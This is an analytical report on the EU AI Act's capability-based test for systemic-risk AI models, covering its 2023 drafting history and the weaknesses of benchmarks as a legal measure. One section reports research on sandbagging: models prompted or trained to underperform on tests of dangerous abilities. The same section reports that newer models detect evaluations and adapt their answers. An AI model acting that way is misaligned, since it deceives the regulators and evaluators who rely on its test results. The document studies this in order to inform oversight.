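At the trilogue of 24 October, the institutions moved towards stricter rules for the most powerful models. They still disagreed about who should set the criteria, according to *AI Act at risk* (2023) by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The Council wanted the Commission to define them within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. Parliament considered the decision too important to delegate and wanted the criteria in the Act.

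By early November the presidency was calling these models "high-impact" and proposing evaluation as a tool for supervising them. Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) reports that the presidency's proposal of 7 November would have required the Commission to use adversarial testing in that supervision.

The next day, the offices of Tudorache and his fellow negotiator Brando Benifei sent members of Parliament a list of four criteria for identifying the most powerful models: the amount of training data, the number of parameters, the training compute, and performance on benchmarks still to be developed. A developer could supply the first three from its own records. The fourth could not have been applied until somebody built the benchmarks, but including it kept measured performance among the law's criteria.

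Researchers at Stanford University suggested a different basis for the distinction on 1 December. In *Towards compromise*, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford CRFM, a research centre for foundation models, argued that governments should scrutinise models because of their impact on society. The law should therefore impose stricter duties once a model had demonstrated significant impact, at a threshold that the AI Office would set and could change quickly. They suggested seven approximate measures:

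- the number of paying customers;
- the number of applications built on the model;
- the number of high-risk applications among them;
- the total number of users of all these applications;
- the number of users of the high-risk ones;
- the number of high-risk fields they cover;
- the number of queries to the model.

Measuring impact would have been difficult too. According to the researchers, every provider would directly know only the number of paying customers. Authorities could track three of the other measures if developers of high-risk systems had to declare which models they used. The rest would need cooperation from distributors or active monitoring of the market. The researchers accepted other kinds of criteria only if nobody had found a satisfactory measure of impact by the time the Act applied. Their approach also has the weakness that Google saw in user numbers, because a newly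 released model has not yet had any impact to measure.

### The draft of 28 November

In mid-November the negotiations nearly broke down. France, Germany and Italy called for a code of conduct instead of binding rules on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The Commission offered a compromise text on 19 November. According to Taylor Wessing, this text replaced "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models" and set extra duties for models that posed a systemic risk, which regulators would initially measure by computing power.

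The evaluation test appears in the presidency's note of 28 November (document 16097/23), which has the same title as its October note, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The note's draft article on classification contains, word for word, the test now in Article 51(1)(a), with its "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The note's definition of high-impact capabilities sets the same standard as the final one in slightly different words.

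In this draft, the evaluation test was one of two equal tests for systemic risk. The other was whether a model had "a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". The law would presume high-impact capabilities above 10^26 FLOP and significant reach from 10,000 registered business users in the EU. As a third route, the AI Office could decide that a model had "capabilities or impact equivalent to those of points a) and b)".

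The presidency told the ambassadors that the proposal "initially classifies" models by two quantitative thresholds, one for compute and one for the number of business users. The Commission would later specify technical details and keep benchmarks up to date. This is the clearest surviving evidence that the negotiators expected the evaluation test to stand in the law as a principle, with the two thresholds used to apply it for the time being.

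However, the draft article did not contain the word "initially", and it did not delay the evaluation test until the Commission had chosen a method. The present dispute about models below the compute threshold comes from this difference between the presidency's explanation and the draft. The explanation supports the view that the test was to wait for a method, but the enacted wording contains no such condition.

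The threshold of 10^26 FLOP would also have made the evaluation test more important. Only seven models exceeded 10^24 FLOP in October 2023 by the count that Bas used, so few if any can have exceeded 10^26. To include the leading models of 2023, a regulator would have had to rely on their reach, a decision by the AI Office or an evaluation.

The November draft also changed how a provider could rebut the presumption. The October plan let it show that its model was not very capable, whereas the new wording required it to show that the model, "although it meets the said requirements", exceptionally presented no systemic risk. Article 52(2) keeps this wording, but the Commission has in effect returned to the October plan by also accepting evidence that a model lacks high-impact capabilities.

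The draft provided for some of the technical work the test would need. The scientific panel would help develop tools for evaluating capabilities, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, would help develop benchmarks. The draft also required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate it with standardised protocols and tools, a duty similar to one in the October note from the Council of the EU. If this requirement had survived, authorities would have had comparable results for models inside and outside the class.

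### The draft of 6 December

The ambassadors approved a revised negotiating mandate on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council's revised negotiating mandate*. Negotiators then worked from the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, dated 6 December, which kept the wording of the evaluation test but changed several surrounding provisions.

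The new text dropped reach as a separate test. The presumption based on 10,000 business users moved to the annex of criteria for designation, and reach also became part of the definition of systemic risk. The drafters seem to have made the change in a hurry. The provision on decisions by the AI Office moved up to point (b) but still referred to capabilities or impact equivalent to those of "points a) and b)", so it referred to itself.

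The final Act corrects the cross-reference in Article 51(1)(b), which now refers only to point (a), but keeps the words "or an impact". In the November draft, "impact" referred to the separate reach test. Now the Commission must look for an impact equivalent to what is in point (a), which mentions only capabilities. The drafting history supports the Commission's view that it can designate a model because of its reach, since the negotiators kept the word "impact" and moved the reach criterion to the annex used for designation. But this history does not remove the conflict with Article 3(65), which ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities.

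The compute threshold fell from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, and the text now specified the "cumulative" amount of compute used in training. The lower threshold extended the presumption to more models, so fewer highly capable models had to be identified by evaluation.

The Commission's power to update the rules changed in two ways. In November, it could update only "the thresholds listed in the paragraphs above", by implementing act. The December text also allowed it to "supplement benchmarks and indicators", which expressly let it fill in the evaluation test, and changed the instrument to a delegated act. In the Council of the EU note, the presidency had preferred implementing acts because they give member states more influence, but it had warned the ambassadors that it might have to make concessions to Parliament on this point.

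This history may also explain why Article 51(3) refers to thresholds in paragraph 1, which contains no number. Both drafts referred to thresholds in the "paragraphs above". Someone probably changed this to "paragraphs 1 and 2" when finalising the text, without intending to create a numerical capability threshold. If so, the reference is only weak evidence that lawmakers had a cut-off score in mind. The separate power to supplement benchmarks does not depend on that reference.

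The annex of designation criteria grew from three items to seven. The November version listed the number of parameters or the training data, the cost of training, and "performance benchmarks". The December version expanded the last item to "benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities", with the examples now in criterion (e) of Annex XIII. The December annex included all four criteria from Parliament's negotiators. Parliament had wanted the criteria in the Act itself, and it got that, but the Commission only has to take them into account.

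The December text also required only providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised protocols and document their evaluation methods in detail. Other providers still had to record test results, but each could choose its own tests. This reduced the burden on smaller developers but made the evaluation test harder to apply, because other models did not need to have results comparable with those of the leading models.

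| Provision | Note of 17 October | Draft of 28 November | Draft of 6 December | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities required | Beyond the state of the art | Match or exceed the most advanced models | As in November | As in November |
| How to measure them | Tools to follow in implementing acts | "Appropriate technical tools and methodologies" | As in November | As in November |
| Compute presumption | Level expected of the best models of 2024/25 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
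| Reach | Separate rules for systems "at scale" | Separate test, presumed met at 10,000 business users | Criterion for designation | Criterion for designation |
| Commission's power over benchmarks | Set measuring tools by implementing act | None in the classification article | Supplement them by delegated act | Supplement them by delegated act |
| Benchmarks in the designation criteria | No list of criteria yet | One of three | One of seven | One of seven |
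| Who must evaluate with standardised tools | All providers | All providers | Providers of models with systemic risk | Providers of models with systemic risk |

### What became of reach

Parliament and Council reached their political deal on 8 December. In the final Act, a model's reach is still part of criterion (f) of Annex XIII and of the definition of systemic risk. That definition is looser than the one in the draft of 6 December, which required both a significant impact because of a model's reach and actual or reasonably foreseeable harm. The significant impact can now come from either the reach or the harm.

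Recital 111 still describes reach almost as the draft of 28 November did, as a second reason to consider that a model presents systemic risks. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, quotes this recital and treats size, impact and reach under Annex XIII as a second basis for classification beside capabilities. But a recital cannot add a condition to an article. Under the November draft, a widely used model would have entered the class automatically, whereas now the Commission has to designate it.

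### Who wrote the evaluation test?

The available documents do not show who wrote the evaluation test. Google asked for performance evaluations in October, and a test based on evaluation appeared in November, so Google's lobbying may have helped. But Google was responding to a presidency proposal that already contained a definition based on capability. The phrase "tools and methodologies" also comes from the presidency's October note, and Google mentioned it only to object to fixing such tools in implementing acts. Google did not get the other changes it wanted. Lawmakers kept the compute threshold, included user numbers in Annex XIII and gave the Commission the power to supplement the benchmarks instead of leaving that to a voluntary code.

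The wording more probably came from officials of the Commission or the Spanish presidency. The heading of the December text refers to changes from a "Commission compromise proposal v2", so the Commission had written at least one earlier version. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that proposals from both institutions guided the final deal and that the Commission's was not public. Taylor Wessing's short summary of the Commission's text of 19 November does not mention an evaluation test, but it could easily have omitted one.

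Neither draft explains why the threshold changed from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP or why the separate reach test was removed. The drafts also don't name any benchmarks, specify how many models count as "the most advanced", or explain how close another model's score must be to theirs to count as a match.

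## Why is it hard to measure whether a model matches the most advanced ones?

Article 51 attaches legal duties to the result of a measurement, so the measurement must meet a higher standard than a public leaderboard. It must capture the capability that the law refers to and give similar results when someone else repeats it. It must also resist manipulation by providers, stay valid as models improve, and be cheap enough to run on every model that might qualify. Researchers have found weaknesses in existing tests on all these counts, although some of these weaknesses matter less for classification than for other uses.

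### Do benchmarks measure capability?

A test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 studies from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. The researchers work at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but do not speak for the Commission. They cite Article 51 as one of the places where EU law relies on benchmarks.

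Weak validity is among the nine problems they describe. A model that passes a bar exam has shown that it can answer exam questions, which is a small part of a lawyer's work. In another example, an image model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors use to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains.

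For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Most of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the articles gave any evidence of validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The sample, drawn from research conferences up to 2024, includes many benchmarks that no regulator would consider, so a careful selection could do better than these averages.

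In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings to check whether the benchmarks measure what they are meant to. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, the rankings from two reasoning tests should match each other more closely than either matches the ranking from a knowledge test, but often they did not. The ranking from one widely reported test of social bias was closer to those from the reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. The scoring method also affected the rankings, and tests judged by another AI model tended to produce similar rankings whatever their subject.

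A regulator cannot assume that a test labelled "reasoning" measures reasoning. This is a serious problem if the Commission wants separate thresholds for separate abilities. It matters less if the Commission wants to measure general capability, because tests with different labels may measure much the same thing.

A valid measure of capability may be a poor measure of danger. Vanschoren (2025) points out in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* that a model can fall short of the most advanced ones on general tests and still be able to help with a cyberattack. A general test could still satisfy Article 3(64), but it is weaker as the predictor of systemic risk that recital 111 calls for.

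### Would a second test give the same result?

A model's score depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and running budget that testers use to bring out what the model can do. Desai and colleagues compared their results with those of HELM, the testing project described earlier, for three models and 14 benchmarks that both covered. On ten benchmarks the results agreed well, with an average rank correlation of 0.74 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). On the other four, where a model had to write an answer that exactly matched the expected one, the correlation was only 0.25, probably because HELM had first shown the models some worked examples. Three models are too few for precise figures, but the result shows that different prompting can change which model ranks higher.

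Tools also make models harder to compare. Six of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' main index let models use tools, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's description of how it ranks models. Scores on these tests depend on both the model and the software around it.

Many recent models can also use more or less computation before answering a question. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the company's leaderboard listed 548 configurations in July 2026, because it counts each setting of a model separately. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computation to get a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. Article 51 does not specify whether a model's capability should be judged at its normal setting or its most expensive one. The word "capabilities" favours the most expensive setting, since a customer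 who can pay for it gets that performance.

Even the rule for counting successes can change whether a model appears to match the most advanced ones. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The top five answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single attempt, so they looked equal. When a model had to succeed consistently on repeated attempts and on close variants of a question, the same five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, a gap of about 12 points.

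Chance adds another source of error. The tasks in a benchmark are a sample of those it might have contained, and a different sample would give a different score. If a model solves a fraction s of n tasks, the usual estimate of this sampling error, called the standard error, is:

SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests models on 66 tasks at a computer's command line. If a model solves 60% of them, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 66), or about 6 percentage points. The 95% margin is roughly twice that on either side, so the model's underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 72%.

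Comparing two models increases the uncertainty, because both scores contain error. Suppose the reference model solves 60% of the 66 tasks and another model solves 45%. The margin of error on the 15-point gap is about 17 points, so the test cannot reliably separate them. With 1,000 tasks, the margin would shrink to about 4 points. Detecting a gap of 2 points would take about 4,600 tasks. Testers can usually reduce both the margin and the number of tasks needed by comparing the models task by task, since a task that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Repeating each task averages out luck in the model's answers, but not luck in the choice of tasks.

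The Commission would therefore have to decide how to treat inconclusive results. If a model counts as matching the reference model whenever a test finds no clear difference between them, small and noisy tests bring more models into the class. If the Commission has to show that a model is at least as good as the reference model, the same tests leave more models out. Benchmark developers offer little help with this, since Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

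### Leaked test questions

Developers train models on text from the internet, which can include published benchmarks and their answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it can lead a model to reproduce a memorized answer instead of solving the problem.

Contamination, where test questions leak into a model's training data, can raise scores very substantially. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 test of GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a website for programming competitions. The model regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021 but none of those added later. This is an extreme case involving one model and one kind of problem, and there is no general figure for how much contamination raises scores. That depends on how many questions leaked and how many of them the model would have answered correctly anyway. Outsiders often cannot check for contamination because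 developers rarely disclose enough. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which only 9 of 30 models came with a report on the overlap between training data and test questions.

Contamination, which occurs when a model has been trained on the test questions, can distort a classification in either direction. A contaminated model may seem to match the most advanced models when it does not. If the reference model is contaminated, its score is too high and other models may wrongly be left out of the class.

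The obvious remedy is to keep the questions secret. Five of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' index, which carry 60% of the total weight, are private. Secret questions are less suitable for a legal procedure than for a company's leaderboard, because a provider that contests its classification can consult the Commission's file and could object that it cannot check a score based on questions it has never seen. If the Commission disclosed the questions, it would need new ones for the next model.

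### How fast do tests wear out?

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near its ceiling that it no longer distinguishes between them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with the expected sampling error. It found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. Of the benchmarks released within the previous two years, 43% were saturated.

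The exact number of saturated benchmarks is uncertain because it depends on how sampling error is calculated. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, the researchers treated a test of 1,000 tasks as if it had only about 32. This inflates the sampling error and makes more benchmarks appear saturated. When they used the ordinary formula, only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same grade on the five-grade saturation scale, although the order from least to most saturated hardly changed.

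The history of Artificial Analysis' index shows the same problem, and this evidence doesn't depend on that formula. VentureBeat reported that the company had made version 4.0 harder because the old tests no longer separated the leading models. The change lowered the top scores from 73 to 50 or below. By August 2026 the leader, Claude Opus 5, had reached 63, although smaller revisions in between make the figures only roughly comparable. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which it considered saturated. Version 5.0 of the index also lists MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and the original Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, as "legacy" evaluations. Only a year earlier, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) had suggested GPQA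 Diamond and MMLU-Pro, among other tests, for use under the Act.

A low score on a saturated test is still good evidence that a model does not match the most advanced ones, but a high score no longer shows that it does. If the Commission set a cut-off score on such a test and never raised it, most new models would eventually reach it.

Scores can also stop rising because the test is faulty. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions. A regulator that mistook such a plateau for the limit of current models' abilities would set its cut-off in the wrong place.

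Developers can make harder tests. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced one in November 2026 that covers fields such as chip design, biology and law, and the best model scored 12%. Such a test leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it may separate low-scoring models poorly. If the best model solves 12% of the tasks, all the others score between zero and 12%, and a difference of one or two points may be chance.

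### Why would anyone want a low score?

Developers usually have reason to raise their scores, because good results attract customers and investors. Article 51 gives some of them a reason to lower their scores, since a high score could bring extra duties. Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging".

It is technically feasible to make a model underperform on a test deliberately. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, while their general performance stayed the same. The researchers also trained models to hide particular abilities or reach a chosen score. Training a model to reach a chosen score is the greater worry for a test with a cut-off, because a provider could aim just below it.

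Commercial pressure limits a provider's temptation to understate its model's capabilities. A company that advertises its model as equal to the best would have trouble persuading the Commission that it is not, and it risks a fine if it supplies misleading information. The temptation is strongest for a provider whose model is close to the cut-off, or for one that uses its model only internally and has no customers to advertise to.

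Such a provider may be able to get a low score without cheating. It could run the test with a plain prompt, no tools and a small computation budget, and report the result truthfully. Unless the rules specify the test conditions, the Commission would find it hard to call this manipulation.

The model itself may also cause errors, because newer models increasingly detect when they are being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such a model may give the answers evaluators expect instead of behaving as it would in daily use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, from the government body's own pre-release testing, that several properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening.

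These findings mainly concern behaviour and oversight. To distort a capability test, a model would have to recognise it and deliberately underperform. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an earlier report by the Institute, reports that models could sometimes underperform when told to, but that there was no evidence yet of them doing so unprompted. The Institute's report predates the models of 2026. On this evidence, a model's ability to recognise tests is a bigger problem for the safety evaluations under Article 55 than for the comparison of capabilities under Article 51, but it makes an unexpectedly low score harder to trust.

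### What does testing cost?

Simple tests take little compute. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on H200 AI chips to test 53 models, or about 20 hours per model, though the total may not include closed models, which run on their developers' own hardware. This is a tiny fraction of the compute used in a 10^25 FLOP training run. Hobbhahn and colleagues add that developers typically run benchmarks anyway.

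But Desai and colleagues used at most 1,000 questions per benchmark and left out any task that took more than one exchange with the model. Tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, need far more computation. Artificial Analysis' index requires more than 6,000 attempts for each model, counting repeats, and some of the tasks are complete pieces of office work or changes to real software. Comparing several settings of a model requires running all the tests again for each setting.

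Vanschoren recommends testing in tiers, with the expensive safety evaluations reserved for models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk fields. This limits the cost per model but doesn't reduce the cost of maintaining the tests, because someone has to keep writing new tasks, protect them from leaks and make sure that every model is tested under the same conditions. Detecting small gaps between models also takes thousands of tasks, which adds to the cost.

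### Is there a scale for general capability?

Even if the individual tests were better, their results would still be hard to combine. The leaderboard that Zhu studied reports most results as percentages, but one test deducts points for false statements and another uses an Elo rating. An Elo rating comes from head-to-head comparisons and has meaning only relative to the other participants. There is no natural way to convert Elo points into percentage points. Zhu put the results on a common scale using the average and spread of each test's scores, but a model's position on that scale depends on which other models are in the sample.

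Text, images, biology and agent tasks also require different tests, and different models have taken different ones. Artificial Analysis' index is text-based and primarily in English, and the company tests image input, speech and other languages separately. Zhu left out the only benchmark with images because too few models had results for it. Including it would have cut the number of configurations with complete results from 96 to at most 66. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that programming tests would not work well for assessing biological capabilities. A model designed for biological sequences may be unable to take an ordinary language test.

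These gaps matter because models do not advance evenly. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a single scale and finds that their position predicts most benchmark results well. But it also cites an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second dimension, which distinguished models that were strong in programming but weak in vision and mathematics. This profile was common among Anthropic's Claude models.

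Any overall score therefore depends on weights that somebody chooses. Artificial Analysis gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, programming, science and a general category. That is reasonable for people buying AI services, but there is no particular reason to think it matches what the Act means by capabilities. If the company doubled the weight of programming, models that specialise in it would rank higher without having changed.

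### Is a ranking enough?

Many of these objections are weaker if the law requires only a ranking, since rankings are more stable than scores. Article 3(64) sets a relative standard, so the Commission needs to know only whether one model is roughly level with certain others. It can judge that without a complete theory of intelligence or an absolute scale.

Zhu found that every pair of the 12 benchmarks studied ranked models in broadly similar ways, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. In a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that best accounts for the differences between models, a single combination accounted for 79% of the variation. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Both studies took their data from Artificial Analysis,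 so the second does not independently confirm the first. But *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, found a higher share of 95% across 23 tasks, although with only ten models.

A relative test is also less sensitive to changes in how capabilities are measured. When Artificial Analysis (2026) corrected its grading in August, scores rose slightly but the rankings stayed largely the same. With a fixed cut-off, that correction could have brought a model into the class even though the model had not improved. If the cut-off is instead the score of a reference model tested under the same conditions, both scores move together. The difficulty of separating reasoning from knowledge also matters less if tests of each rank the models in a similar order.

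Ranking models does not correct distortions that affect only one of them. A model ranks higher if it has seen leaked test questions, and lower if it deliberately underperforms (sandbagging) or is tested with a smaller computation budget than its competitors. Agreement among text-based tests also does not show how the same models would rank on images or biology.

Ranking is also least reliable near the top, where the legal cut-off would be. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.79 means that two tests will rank about one in five pairs of models in opposite orders. In most of these pairs, the two models will have similar ability, as a model near the cut-off and the reference model would. The high correlations come partly from comparing old models with new ones. Zhu found that release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor, since newer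 models tend to be better at nearly everything.

Benchmark results may agree less among models of the same generation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the share of variation across four benchmarks that one component could account for fell from 92% in the year to March 2024 to 64% after September 2024, when models designed for step-by-step reasoning arrived. The later figure is based on only four models, so it is weak evidence. Zhu's larger sample also suggests that a single number misses some differences between models. Several factors together predicted a model's result on a withheld benchmark slightly better than one factor did, although one factor did better under some statistical methods.

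If one component explains a large share of the variation in models' test scores, that does not prove that models have a single underlying ability. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), principal component analysis is not a testable model of the data, unlike methods that assume specific hidden abilities and can turn out to be wrong. This may not matter much for classification, because a ranking can be useful without a correct explanation. The Commission could use a ranking with some confidence to decide that a model far behind the leaders is outside the class, but for a model only slightly behind them, the answer could change with the choice of tests.

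## How could benchmark scores decide a classification?

Before a ranking can serve as a legal test, someone has to decide which benchmarks count, how to combine them and where to set the cut-off. In 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed a method that combines a model's results on several benchmarks into a single score. Under their proposal, a model has high-impact capabilities if it scores at least as high as a reference model.

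The Joint Research Centre released the study in October 2025 as one of six external studies meant to inform the implementation of the Act. Fifteen outside experts worked on the six studies in close collaboration with the AI Office. The study carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's opinion, and it leaves open whether its method is a suitable tool under Article 51(1)(a). It describes its calculation as a proof of concept with many known failures.

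### One score from many

The method comes from research on scaling laws, the regular relationships between the compute used in training and a model's performance. Researchers usually find these laws by training similar models at several sizes, which is expensive, and the result holds only for models built the same way. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead collected benchmark results for 77 existing models from 21 families and looked for a pattern common to all of them.

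They found it using principal component analysis. Suppose there are only two benchmarks, and each model is a point on a chart with one score on each axis. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the other, so the points form a long, narrow cloud. The first principal component is a model's position along the length of that cloud, and the second is its position across the width. With more benchmarks the cloud has more dimensions, but the first component is still the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models.

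In the data of Ruan and colleagues, the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three for about 97%. The first was a weighted average of all the benchmarks, so the researchers interpreted it as general capability. The second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming. Within each family, the components rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute:

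S ≈ θ log(C) + ν

S is the capability measure and C is the training compute, while θ and ν differ between families. So two developers can use the same compute and get models that differ in capability. The researchers also used the components to predict results on harder tasks from the results of weaker models, including how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, such predictions are more accurate than those based on compute or parameter counts.

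Hobbhahn and colleagues use only part of this research. Their method needs no compute figures and makes no predictions. It measures general capability by the first component alone, although the earlier research used three components to predict performance on harder tasks.

Article 3(64) leaves open whether a model must match the most advanced models in every ability or only in some. Using a single weighted score settles this by letting strength in one field make up for weakness in another. A model that equals the best only at programming would probably stay outside the class.

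### Which benchmarks to use

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest five criteria for choosing benchmarks, and recommend that a multi-disciplinary group of experts help with the choice.

- **Acceptance.** Researchers and developers should generally accept the benchmark. Signs of this include more than 100 citations, or developers using it to compare their leading models.
- **Generality.** It should measure general capabilities or add skills that the other benchmarks miss.
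- **Room at the top.** It must not be saturated. The authors count a benchmark as saturated when the three best models are all within one percentage point of the highest possible score.
- **Availability.** Providers who test their own models need access to all the questions, in a convenient format.
- **Cost.** Running it should not cost more than about $1,000 or take one skilled person more than three days. If it does, the regulator can pick a smaller set of tasks.

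Some of these criteria conflict with each other or with the method. Public questions are easy for providers to use but also leak easily into training data, so the paper suggests that the regulator could add hidden ones. The paper also calls for benchmarks that are as diverse as possible, but the more they differ, the less of the variation a single component is likely to capture.

The authors propose six benchmarks:

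| Benchmark | Task | Authors' comments in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Questions on many subjects, with ten possible answers each | Possibly almost saturated |
| GPQA-diamond | Science questions that can take an expert over 30 minutes | Not saturated in February |
| MATH-level-5 | The hardest of five levels of mathematics problems | Apparently not saturated in February |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | Plausibly saturated in May |
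| SWE-bench Verified | Programming tasks for agents | Use about 50 of the 500 tasks |
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning engineering for agents | Use the smaller "lite" version |

They tried out their method on only the first four, so their worked example doesn't test how well models act as agents.

### Calculating the score

The calculation has five steps:

1. Run the benchmarks on many models, from weak to strong, and enter the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The authors used 33 models.
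2. Standardise each column by subtracting its average from every score and dividing by a measure of its spread. This puts the benchmarks on a common scale.
3. Find the first principal component of the standardised table, which gives a weight for each benchmark.
4. Multiply each of a model's standardised scores by the weight for that benchmark, and add up the results.
5. Choose a reference model and use its total as the cut-off.

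If x is a model's score on a benchmark, m the average, s the spread and w the weight, the total is:

Score = Σ w(x − m) / s

The averages, spreads and weights stay the same for every model, so the authors could simplify this to a formula that takes raw scores, written as fractions of 1:

Score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

Here P is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, L on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval. A model with average results on all four benchmarks scores zero. GPQA-diamond has the largest coefficient because the 33 models' results varied least on it, so a difference of one percentage point counts for more. After standardisation, the four benchmarks have nearly equal weights, from 23% for HumanEval to 26% for MMLU-Pro.

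The authors used OpenAI's GPT-4o as their reference model. Its scores were 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902, in the order of the formula:

1.911 + 1.436 + 1.095 + 1.786 − 5.25 ≈ 0.98

With unrounded weights, the authors got 0.993. Eight other models scored higher, so nine of the 33 would have high-impact capabilities.

The next model on the list is Mistral Large 2411, released in November 2024 by the French company Mistral AI. It scored 0.697, 0.419, 0.556 and 0.866:

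1.812 + 1.370 + 1.279 + 1.715 − 5.25 ≈ 0.93

The paper's figure is 0.942, so Mistral Large misses the cut-off by 0.051. The model beat GPT-4o by 8 percentage points in mathematics but trailed it by 2 to 4 points on each of the other benchmarks.

GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, and each correct answer adds about 0.017 to the total. Mistral Large answered about 83 correctly and needed four more to pass the cut-off. The standard error of its result is √(0.419 × 0.581 / 198), or about 3.5 percentage points. That equals about seven questions, so a different sample of equally hard questions could easily have put Mistral Large in the class.

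Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version for regulators who want something easier to explain. It puts every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average, with weights from the same analysis or from the regulator. With equal weights, Mistral Large averages about 63.5% and again falls short of GPT-4o, which averages 63.8%, by an even less meaningful margin.

### Testing in stages

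Most models are clearly less capable than the leaders, so running every benchmark on them would waste money. The authors therefore propose three stages, with percentages that they call illustrative:

1. The provider runs MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65% does not have high-impact capabilities, and testing stops.
2. The provider runs GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with minimum scores of 40% and 45%.
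3. The provider runs the remaining benchmarks and calculates the full score.

In the paper's table, 19 of the 33 models score below 65% on MMLU-Pro, so the cheapest stage removes more than half. The paper does not specify whether a model drops out at the second stage if it misses one of the two minimums or only if it misses both. If missing one is enough, 11 models reach the final stage; otherwise 13 do. The two models affected are Llama 3.1 405B, which misses the science minimum, and Claude 3 Opus, which misses the mathematics minimum. Both have totals well below GPT-4o's, and the screen removes none of the nine models that reach the cut-off.

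### How stable is the ranking?

In the authors' data, the first component accounts for 69% of the variation, the second for 18% and the third for 6%. The authors acknowledge that this is less than Ruan and colleagues found. The classification uses only the first component, so nearly a third of the variation between models does not affect it.

To check how much the ranking depends on particular data, the authors changed the table and ranked the models again. They compared the old and new rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models stays in the same order and −1 if every pair swaps places. Among 33 models there are 528 pairs, so each value corresponds to a number of swaps:

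| Change to the data | Kendall's tau | Pairs that swapped places |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of 2.5 percentage points | 0.97 | 9 |
| Random noise of 5 points | 0.91 | 23 |
| Random noise of 10 points | 0.82 | 48 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 | 18 to 23 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 | 31 to 53 |

For the largest amount of noise, the study reports both 0.72 and 0.82, but only 0.82 corresponds to a whole number of pairs. The study also removed models at random, repeating each test 100 times. Tau averaged 0.98 with 20 models removed and 0.81 with 30.

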